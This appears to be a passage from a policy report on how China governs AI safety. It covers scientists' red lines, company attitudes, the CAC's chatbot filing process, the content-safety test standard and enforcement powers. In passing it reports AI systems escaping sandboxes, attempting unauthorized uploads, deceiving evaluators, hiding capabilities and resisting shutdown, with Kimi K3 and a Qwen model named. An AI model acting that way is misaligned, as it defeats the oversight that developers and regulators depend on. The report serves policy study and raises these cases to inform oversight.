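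The exchange on testing practices that Bessent hopes for would need bodies on both sides that can test models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize action, an agreement between leaders creates "a channel rather than a process". In China, those abilities are spread across institutions. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models, and the CAC can block a public service. If American officials asked CnAISDA how a new Chinese model had performed on a biological skills test, CnAISDA would have to ask one of its members, which might not have had access to the model before its release.

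## Whether safety-minded scientists speak for the companies

Foreign audiences mostly hear about Chinese concern over catastrophic AI risk from a few senior scientists, several of whom lead CnAISDA. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, collected hopeful Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The summary in 4o4 AI's piece of the same title quotes two of these scientists, Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi. Company leaders have rarely talked this way in public. A few people at Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have put their names to similar concerns, but the scientists' views are a poor guide to what the companies will do.

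### What the scientists have said and signed

| Scientist | Position | On record | Link to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Signed the Beijing and Shanghai statements | Former students work in AI companies |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Signed the Beijing statement and a 2023 warning about extinction | President of Baidu until 2019 |
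| Xue Lan | Heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Signed the Beijing statement | Unclear |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Signed the Beijing statement and the 2023 warning | Unclear |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Signed the Shanghai statement | Ran AI at the retailer JD.com, then founded a start-up |

The statements in the table come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in Britain in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its makers about whether it might do any of these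 things. At the third meeting, in Venice that September, they asked developers to make a convincing case that any model whose capabilities pass set thresholds is safe before deploying it. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 repeated the demand for safety assurances and called for red lines that outsiders can verify.

According to 4o4 AI, Yao said that "[o]nce large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", and Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Zhou is known for the more practical idea that a model's safety should improve as fast as its capabilities, which his laboratory calls the AI-45° Law.

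Other senior Chinese scientists have different priorities. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "[d]evelopment is paramount". Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that he was answering calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow the most advanced work. Gong Ke, who runs a state-linked institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace. Xue, who moderated, was more cautious and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

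Gao did make an exception for systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, which he would restrict. This position is close to the first of the Beijing red lines. He and the signatories of the Beijing statement may therefore agree about the most dangerous systems but disagree about how much caution the rest require.

### What company leaders say

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua makes the strongest claim that the companies share these worries. Her *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among the leaders of top laboratories on both sides of the Pacific. Her Chinese examples are Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu. She writes that both had recently discussed artificial general intelligence in public and emphasized long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment.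 But she quotes neither man, and a safety evaluation in China may be a test of content control, so her summary does not show that Liang had pathogens or runaway agents in mind. Xiao was also arguing for government talks, which gave her a reason to stress common ground.

Tang's emphasis was different in January 2026, when he spoke at a Beijing conference that Zhipu organized with Tsinghua. Zhipu's shares had begun trading two days earlier. Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US* quotes him as saying that the gap with American models "may actually be widening" and that Chinese companies should "represent China to push AGI further for the world". Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said there was a less than 20 percent chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs within three to five years. Yang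 Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, promoted his company's newest models.

Bloomberg doesn't report any of them mentioning catastrophic risk, although a short news story leaves out most of what people say at a conference. They worried about falling behind. Lin also complained that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to research on its next models. Such a team has little computing power left for long safety experiments. Graylin heard a similar complaint at the Shanghai conference in July.

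Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has gone further than the others by signing the Beijing statement two months before his company joined the Seoul commitments.

In May 2026 Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described people in the Chinese industry as focused on chip restrictions, model filings, content compliance, rules for human-like chatbots and copyright in training data. This focus is unsurprising, since most of these issues can delay a launch or cost a company money within months. The description is a generalization, but it matches Graylin's account of laboratories that treat safety as compliance.

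### Where the two groups overlap

If the scientists represented the industry, company staff would probably sign similar statements, as Zhang Peng did. In autumn 2025, Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek co-wrote an article in *Science* on China's AI regulation with Zhou Hui, Zhang Linghan and others. Zhou and Zhang were the main drafters of two scholarly proposals for an AI law. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the article warns of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models, advises more caution with frontier models, and urges Chinese developers to be more transparent and provide better evidence for their safety measures.

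This is the best evidence that some people inside the companies are concerned about extreme risks. Fu and Wu asked for more than their employers were doing, at least in public. The article also suited the employers in some respects, since it argued for simpler rules and described the exemption for open-source models as good for innovation. Fu and Wu's co-authorship did not commit either company to the article's positions.

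Company researchers also write technical papers with academics. Alibaba staff worked with Renmin and Zhejiang universities on a way to locate safety-related features inside a language model, and 01.AI worked with Tsinghua on automated red-teaming of search agents. These projects could spread useful methods, but researchers can work on them without sharing Yao's fears about human survival.

Companies have done much less to adopt the red lines. The AIIA commitments, made nine months after the Beijing meeting, contain no such limits. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong written after DeepSeek released V3.2, claims that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy. Zhipu missed the Paris deadline even though its chief executive had endorsed the red lines in person. Zhou's own laboratory and Concordia AI made the fullest Chinese attempt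 to turn such limits into thresholds.

Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba limited their models' cyberattack skills in autumn 2026, mainly to withhold them from human users. This is related to the red line about cyberattacks, though that line concerns models that attack on their own. No public evidence connects the companies' decisions to the scientists.

The scientists could also influence companies through paid positions. Zhang Ya-Qin left Baidu before chatbots became its main focus, and Zhou's laboratory competes with the companies. It is unclear whether any of the five advises DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot, or owns shares in them. Owning shares would give a scientist better access to a company, but also a financial reason to say what suits it. Tang is both a Tsinghua professor and a founder of Zhipu, and in January he talked mainly about catching up with the United States.

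Outside scholars have raised existential risk directly with at least one company. On April 3, 2025, Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, told Alibaba in a presentation that existential risk was more critical than national and military security. AI Safety in China reports that he cited Yao and the Canadian scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Two weeks later, Alibaba and a state standards institute published a detailed chapter on the company's safety work. The chapter concentrated on Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks. It was probably mostly written before Lu spoke, so it is better evidence of Alibaba's earlier approach than of his influence.

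Former students are the hardest channel to assess. Yao Shunyu, who leads Tencent's AI work, attended Andrew Yao's undergraduate program at Tsinghua and later worked at OpenAI. At the January conference he urged the industry to work on long-term memory and self-learning. Self-learning need not break the red line on self-improvement, which allows self-improvement with human approval, but it is the kind of ability that makes the line relevant. Under his leadership Tencent also published its biology results for Hy4 and limited the model's cyber training. Either step could reflect his education, his time at OpenAI or Tencent's commercial interests. Yang Zhilin also studied at Tsinghua, but with Tang rather than Andrew Yao, so a Tsinghua degree is weak evidence of which professor's views a founder adopted.

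### Chinese reactions to "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

No employee of a Chinese company was among the first 1,134 signatories. akrolsmir (2026) copied the whole list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta employed 1,116 of the signatories, and most of the other 18 worked for smaller American companies. The list shows an employer even for the 267 people who signed anonymously, so the finding covers them too. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later gave the total as 1,324, so the copy leaves out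 roughly 190 people who signed after it was made.

The absence of Chinese names is weak evidence about what Chinese engineers think. The letter was a petition to Washington, which restricts their employers' access to chips, and signing it could have looked disloyal at home. The same appeal to Beijing would be a fairer test. Some American signatories wanted China involved. One OpenAI employee wrote in a comment that people might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown and should prepare for it now.

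The immediate official response to the letter was muted. The day after the letter, Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. Xiao's essay five weeks later cites a call by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for urgent action but doesn't mention the letter.

Chinese engineers became more vocal in September, as the debate moved from the letter to Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026) collected several of their posts. Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on the Qwen team, argued that a pause would be manageable for people who already have resources but not for those still building a career. He posted this on September 11, the day before Amodei's essay, so he was objecting to the general idea of a pause. Lin, who had left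 Qwen by then, complained that Americans were telling the Chinese to slow down just as they tried to speed up. Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax, asked why the same people always got to change the rules.

Amodei's essay gave them further reason for suspicion. He wanted tighter chip restrictions and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. He predicted that, if carried out well, these measures would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. A Chinese engineer could agree with him about the dangers and still reject these measures.

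In October a DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the V4.1 models gave a different objection. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. None of these four people spoke for a company. Three posted on X, which China blocks, so the group may be unusually engaged in arguments with Americans. Still, all four judged a slowdown by who would lose from it, whereas the Beijing statement treats uncontrolled AI as a danger to everyone.

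State media took a similar line to the engineers. China Daily called the American proposals "self-serving", and a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "[f]earmongering", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. On the day the editorial appeared, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which says AI is showing a tendency toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Amodei had made the same development central to his argument. In this case the official framework was closer to the scientists' position than the engineers' posts were.

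### Policy entrepreneurs or a permitted voice

One explanation is that the scientists are policy entrepreneurs, people who promote an idea until officials adopt it. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that groups inside China had raised the risks of advanced AI and gained some traction with the leadership, but that the technology's progress mattered more. TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework six months after the Beijing meeting, which fits this explanation. That version's scenario of AI that copies itself and seeks power corresponds to two of the five red lines, and version 3.0 added models that deceive their evaluators, which is close to a third.

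The match suggests that the scientists may have influenced TC260's framework, but foreign researchers had discussed all these dangers for years, and the drafters could have read them directly. The framework also only warns that systems might do these things, while the scientists wrote that no system should. Geopolitechs judged in 2025 that academic debate, though intense, had limited effect on policymaking.

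Beijing may instead let the scientists speak because they reassure foreigners. Critics cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suspect that China will use talks on AI safety as a performative cover for complaints about export controls. Yao and Zeng could be sincere even if the critics are right about the government. Still, Zeng's public role shows how closely a scientist's message can follow the state's. He had warned the Security Council about extinction, but in *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management*, published in the state-owned Global Times, Zeng (2026) wrote that China's commitment to beneficial AI "is not rhetorical" and praised the country's "whole-of-nation approach" as an institutional advantage.

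The permitted-voice explanation doesn't fit the domestic record well. If the message were only for foreign audiences, officials would have had no need to include loss of control in Chinese-language technical standards work or to have a CAC official warn about escaping models. Both explanations could be true, since a government may tolerate a scientist because he is useful abroad and later accept some of what he says. The harder test is whether any of the five would publicly criticize a Chinese developer, as they had occasion to do when Kimi K3 escaped from the British sandbox. Xue's December warning applied to every company building leading models, and in the press accounts he named none of them.

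## What regulators are told and the public is not

Chinese developers tell their regulator much more about their models than they tell the public. Before a company opens a chatbot to people in mainland China, it must send the CAC a dossier and let officials test the service. Outsiders later see an entry on a public list. The dossiers could contain the frontier-risk tests that companies don't publish, but the known requirements are almost entirely about content safety, and there is no public evidence that the CAC routinely asks for more.

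### Who has to file

In July 2023, China's CAC and six other central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. This roughly covers services that could influence what many people think or do. Companies that sell access through a programming interface also count as providers.

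*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers described two parallel systems. The older one, an online algorithm registry dating from 2022, is largely a formality. The newer one, known as large-model filing, involves repeated testing before launch. It generally applies to all public-facing generative AI, and officials may extend it to some products for business customers.

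A business that only connects its app to a model someone else has filed registers with the local CAC office and does not have to submit a safety assessment, according to the Guangzhou city government's guide for applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Model developers apply to the CAC office of the province or province-level city where they are located. *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Mok, 2024) summarizes the Shanghai office's notice, under which a Shanghai company such as MiniMax would file with that office.

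### From the dossier to the public list

The company first gets a form from the provincial office and assesses its own service. Under the Guangzhou guide, it then submits the assessment report, descriptions of the algorithm and training data, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for staff who label data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also provides two kinds of test account, one with the company's added content filters and one without, so that officials can see how the model behaves unfiltered.

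The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If it is dissatisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office passes the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A company that fails at this stage has to start over.

One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail the tests, because a company can keep adjusting its model and trying again. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the tests, but they did not know to whom. The CAC does not publish the testers' questions. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content control to come first, and Colville cites Sheehan's description of CAC staff repeatedly questioning new models about the most sensitive political topics of the day.

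Scholars disagree about whether this process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who had observed that many firms now only register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. The CAC may also take down services that have not filed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

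The CAC gives each approved service a filing number and adds it to a public list, but it does not publish failed or abandoned applications. The list had 346 services at the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By the end of February 2026 it had 796, and another 481 applications had registered through an easier route, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

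There are about 40 new filings a month. In Beijing, which had the most, officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Regulators could still examine a few powerful models closely, but they are unlikely to run long experiments on every applicant's model.

### The standard behind the dossier

Companies prepare much of the dossier using GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that contains the 2,000-question requirement. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and 01.AI among the organizations that drafted the standard, which was issued in April 2025 and took effect on November 1. It is a recommended standard and has no legal force of its own, but Bit Wise explains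 in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an analysis of the 2024 draft, that it could become binding in practice because developers use it to prepare their filings.

The standard sorts 31 risks into five groups:

- Eight are violations of "core socialist values", from inciting subversion to spreading pornography or harmful falsehoods.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
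- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and health.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

Developers must check their training data for the first four groups. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, they examine a random sample and must skip the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They sample the data again after collection and then filter all of it. Evaluators then check a sample of at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. They also use software to check at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be clean.

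These limits are a compromise. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026), the 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required all training data to meet the government's information controls, which could have set Chinese companies back by months. The final version applied the controls to output the public can see. The standard brought back checks on training data but allowed some error.

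A company needs three sets of questions to test its model's answers. The main set has at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose which risks the other 870 cover. The second set has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, heroic martyrs, gender and health. Without the third set, a company could pass by training its model to refuse anything sensitive.

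### A chatbot that passes

Suppose a company files a chatbot that produces only text in Chinese, and evaluators use the smallest samples the standard allows.

| Check | Sample | Pass mark | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable | 100 bad answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused | 15 answers it should not have given |
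| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused | 15 needless refusals |

The first check is done twice, once by hand and once with software, and the model must score at least 90 percent each time. Foreign evaluators would call this an attack success rate of roughly 10 percent or less, on questions that need not include any jailbreaks. The questions target the risks, and the 90 percent mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, so it does not mean that a tenth of the answers customers see are illegal.

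The risks do not have separate pass marks. If the company wrote the minimum of 20 questions about endangering someone's health and the model answered all of them badly, it would use only 20 of its 100 permitted failures. Political risks face a stricter check because they also appear among the questions the model must refuse, but the 95 percent pass mark for those questions is also an average.

Bit Wise reports that provincial offices often expect higher scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services. NetEase advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, which would allow nine wrong answers out of 300 instead of 15. Developers run the standard's tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders said that essentially nobody did. An anonymous technology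 worker in Beijing argued that companies could conceal training data that breaks the rules. Officials can catch bad answers with their test accounts, but hidden data would be much harder to find.

### What the filing covers of frontier risk

None of the 31 risks is about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control as such. A company could classify instructions for making a pathogen under terrorism, national security or danger to health, but it does not have to include any questions about them. Even if it did, an average pass mark would be a poor safeguard, because a regulator can tolerate a few politically awkward answers in a thousand but perhaps not one accurate protocol for a dangerous virus.

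The question bank is also unsuited to testing for these dangers. Bit Wise points out that the draft standard did not require developers to try to trick a model into giving a forbidden answer, although Colville treats the question bank as China's version of red-teaming. The final version also relies on questions and answers, though it does require developers to watch for malicious inputs, prepare emergency measures and look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. These measures are useful, but none would show whether a model can design a pathogen or deceives its evaluators.

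In its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as its use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no tests for these risks, but companies were to follow the document when they assessed their services for filing. The drafters removed the passage from the May 2024 draft of the national standard that followed, and it is not in the final version.

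Four months after that draft, TC260 returned to these dangers in version 1.0 of its Governance Framework, thus moving them from a document tied to filing into a non-binding one. Some of the drafters may have regretted the move. The main drafters listed include Zhang Linghan and a Wu Shaoqing, presumably the DeepSeek employee who later joined Zhang in warning of "extreme risks" in *Science*. One innocent explanation for the move is that a pass-or-fail standard for services needs measurable criteria, and nobody had agreed on any for deception or self-replication. This explanation is less convincing for malware and weapons, where a developer can at least write questions and count refusals.

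The filing process gives the CAC valuable access to models before their public launch in China. With an account that bypasses the company's filters, officials could ask a model for malware or a pathogen protocol today and examine the answers without a new law. Measuring what the model can really do would take specialists and more time.

### Models that a company only offers for download

The Interim Measures apply to services for the mainland public. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service. The text does not mention open weights, but on a plain reading a developer that only uploads a model for others to download does not have to file it. A company that runs that model as a public chatbot in China must file, and could not use the easier registration route because it would be running the model itself instead of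 calling a filed service.

The system also covers products that run on a user's own device. The standard has a section on models installed on devices, and in July 2026 the CAC announced that seven generative AI services on phones had completed filing, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026). The phone maker still offers a service it can update and filter, unlike a developer that has only published weights.

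DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot all run public services, so they cannot avoid the CAC. But a filing for a company's chatbot does not necessarily cover every model whose weights it publishes. The company might release a research model that it never puts in its Chinese app, or publish weights abroad before the domestic service is ready. Bit Wise thought that some companies might launch products overseas while waiting for approval at home. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users twelve days before releasing the weights, so it first had a service that fell under the rules, but the Measures do not require that order.

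TC260 also dropped a rule that could have indirectly brought open models into the system. Its 2024 document required any provider building on another company's foundation model to use one that had been filed. The national standard has no such clause, so a business can apply with a product based on an unfiled open model, provided the product itself passes.

### Incident reports

Companies must also report some problems to officials. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content has to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If it finds a customer using the service for illegal activities, it must act against them, keep records and report the case. If Moonshot noticed someone using its Kimi app to plan a cyberattack, for example, it would have to tell the authorities, even if the public never found out.

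Since November 2025, companies that operate networks in China have also had to report cybersecurity incidents within hours. DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) describes these as events that harm networks, information systems or their data and applications, and that negatively affect the nation, society or the economy. Attacks, human error and software defects can all cause them.

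Law firms disagree about how serious a cybersecurity incident must be before it has to be reported. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) puts the threshold at "relatively large" incidents, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* describes the rules as covering even minor ones. Either way, an AI agent that broke into a Chinese company's servers and caused serious damage would probably count, but a model that hid its abilities during a laboratory test would not, because no network was harmed.

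The incident rules probably did not oblige Moonshot or Alibaba to report the known incidents involving their models either, because neither test environment belonged to a network operator in China. Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox that belonged to the UK AI Security Institute, and the upload attempt that Cohere attributed to a Qwen model took place in Cohere's own test. The two companies may have told the CAC anyway.

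MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that TC260's guidelines sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories, including content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. The guidelines would help a company plan for a chatbot that starts producing banned material, but less so for a model that resists being shut down.

### What English-language assessments miss

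Foreign indexes that grade developers on public documents cover only part of this record. An assessor who reads only English safety reports would miss the filing process and the incident reports, and could conclude that a Chinese company had done no testing before launch when it had tested its model on thousands of questions and gone through two levels of official review.

Some of the missing evidence is public but in Chinese. In February 2024, Alibaba published a white paper describing its approach to content safety from training data to the finished service, and Bit Wise found that it followed the outline of the official requirements. That April, Alibaba asked regulators to be more lenient about training data and to put more of the restrictions on output. Both documents show how the company balances safety against development. Because they mainly concern content safety, Alibaba deserves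 more credit for openness but not credit for frontier testing.

Listing documents are another source, and some are in English. When Zhipu sought to list in Hong Kong, it warned investors that it had to comply with at least six AI regulations. According to The New York Times, the rules made Zhipu a gatekeeper against information that the government considers illegal. The company said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant, and that failing to comply "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences".

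A company wants to look careful in a safety report, but in a prospectus it has reason to admit what could go wrong, because investors may hold it responsible for leaving something out. Zhipu's warning is therefore good evidence that content rules burden the company. It is weaker evidence about frontier risk. The Times mentions no biological or cyber testing, but a newspaper quotes only a little of such a document. The full prospectus would be worth searching for any description of safety staff, evaluations or the Seoul commitments that Zhipu had signed. MiniMax is also listed in Hong Kong, so its filings would be worth searching too.

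### Why unseen filings are not evidence of frontier tests

There is also no good reason to assume that the dossiers contain the missing frontier tests. The Guangzhou guide lists no such test among the required documents, the national standard has no category for them, and the lawyers who guided companies through filing talked about content. Firms such as NetEase, which are paid to prepare companies for the CAC's demands, would have reason to advertise help with biological or cyber evaluations if regulators had begun to require them. Singer, speaking to The New York Times, contrasted California's law, which makes companies plan for loss of control and mass deaths, with Chinese rules that focus on information control and data protection.

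Much of this evidence is old, which is the best reason for doubt. Bit Wise's interviews date from 2024, when the procedures were changing every few months. Since then a senior CAC official has warned about models that escape their sandboxes, and officials may have begun asking the strongest developers about this privately. A company might also volunteer its results. An unnamed source has said DeepSeek tests for frontier risks internally, though that does not show it sent the results to anyone. Private exchanges with a few companies are therefore quite possible, though routine frontier testing through the filing system seems unlikely.

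Article 19 of the Interim Measures forbids officials and outside assessors from leaking commercial secrets they learn during assessments and inspections. It does not stop a company from publishing its own test results, so confidentiality does not explain the lack of published results.

### What outsiders can learn without the dossiers

The public list is useful for research. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* uses the government's registration data to study the country's AI industry. Researchers could also compare filing dates with the release dates of models and weights to see whether weights tend to come out before the filing. The list is less useful when a service keeps its name through several generations of models. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after "important" updates but does not define the word, so an entry for DeepSeek does not show whether anyone assessed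 its newest model.

The older algorithm registry contains short public descriptions of how each algorithm works and what it is for. Enforcement also shows regulators' priorities. According to Merits & Tree, the CAC said in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign against abuses in AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. Chambers describes the criminal prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, over pornographic content. A penalty for skipping a biological risk test would be strong evidence that the rules had changed.

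Revisions of the standard would be an even earlier sign, because TC260 circulates drafts for comment. If the next draft includes a risk category for weapons or loss of control, with a minimum number of questions and its own pass mark, the dossiers will almost certainly cover those risks too. New interviews with lawyers and filing agents could show whether regulators already ask for more than the standard requires.

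The companies could easily settle much of this themselves. Zhipu or Alibaba could state whether its latest assessment included questions about pathogens and cyberattacks, how many it included, how often the model refused, and whether the testers used jailbreaks. None of that would reveal the questions or help an attacker, and a company that had already done this work for the CAC would only need to copy the figures from its report.

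## How the party-state could impose safety practice

Zhipu or Alibaba could publish frontier-risk results voluntarily, but Beijing has many ways to make them do so. In 2026 regulators penalized ByteDance over missing AI labels, and new rules on humanlike chatbots led ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to shut down features that millions of people used. Officials are not publicly known to have used the same powers to make a developer test a model for frontier risk.

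### Laws and fines

The state can fine technology companies heavily once it has a law to enforce. In the crackdown that began in 2020, the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and, at the last minute, stopped its affiliate Ant Group from going public, as Singer and Sheehan (2025) recount in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. They also opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. Alibaba was already developing AI, but the fine was unrelated to its models.

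The Cybersecurity Law would be an obvious place for safety duties, but its article on AI places none on developers. Lawmakers added Article 20 in October 2025, in the chapter on state support for cybersecurity. According to AI Safety in China, it commits the government to support AI research, provide data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. Other parts of the law do bind companies, and the CAC cited the law against ByteDance in 2026. To use it for frontier risk, lawmakers would have to add a duty on companies, such as testing a model's biological capabilities before release.

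In November 2026 the National Data Administration, which sets data policy, proposed something closer to such a duty. Its draft would require AI companies to take reasonable measures to keep models from producing content that endangers national security or the public interest, or departs from mainstream values. A company that had obeyed the law and taken such measures could cite them to reduce or escape liability, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), a Hong Kong financial news report. Instructions for making a pathogen would presumably endanger the public interest. If courts used TC260's Governance Framework to judge which measures are reasonable, companies would have a legal reason to follow it. But the clause on mainstream values suggests the drafters were at least as concerned with content control as with safety.

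The Emergency Response Law is another possible basis. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* points out that the law also covers preventing emergencies and detecting them early, so officials might use it to watch for dangerous models before anything goes wrong. Under TC260's 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies, incidents already fall into four levels of severity, and companies should notify regulators of significant ones. AI Safety in China gives large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest level.

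### Mandatory and recommended standards

Chinese national standards are either mandatory (coded GB) or recommended (GB/T). The standard on labeling AI-generated content is mandatory. *AI Safety in China* describes the standard used for chatbot filings, which is formally a recommended one, and two companion standards as de facto requirements.

One of the companion standards covers data annotation, the labeling of examples that teach a model how to behave. Developers must use at least 200 labeled examples for each risk when they adjust a model after its main training. An earlier draft would have required 30 percent of all annotations to serve safety, but the final version requires 3 percent. TC260 can therefore set rules for how companies train their models, although it seems willing to reduce the burden on them.

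The committee could extend these rules to frontier risk without a new law by adding pathogens and cyberattacks to its list of 31 risks. Developers would then have to train their models on those subjects and include them in their tests. Two hundred examples would probably not protect a model against determined jailbreaks, and they would not measure its capabilities. China has begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety, which could go further.

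### Summonses and app stores

Regulators often start with a summons, in which officials call in a company's managers, tell them what is wrong and order them to fix it. On April 28, 2026, the CAC announced that local authorities had summoned the operators of three ByteDance products for failing to label AI-generated content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies the products as the video editor CapCut, the image and video generator Dreamina, and Catbox (Maoxiang in Chinese), an app for creating virtual characters. The authorities also issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel". Penalties on individuals give managers a personal reason to comply, but Reuters noted that the CAC released no details, so it is unclear how severe these penalties were.

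When the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) penalized AI platforms for failing to label AI-generated content, it relied on the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures on generative AI and the labeling rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). The draft labeling rules had no penalties of their own and left the CAC to apply penalties from other laws, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*. They also required app stores to check that a service could label its output before offering the app. An app store can thus keep a service from users without any fine or court case.

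In February the CAC had already published a batch of cases against platforms that spread unlabeled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. The broadcasting regulator also ran a campaign against AI-altered videos of classic television dramas, revolutionary history and heroic figures. Platforms had removed nearly 29,000 of these videos by the end of March, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026).

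An inspector can check for a label by making a video in CapCut and looking at the result, but could not tell from an app whether its developer had tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. To enforce a rule on frontier risk, the CAC would need the developer's test records or evaluators who could repeat the tests.

### The rules on humanlike chatbots

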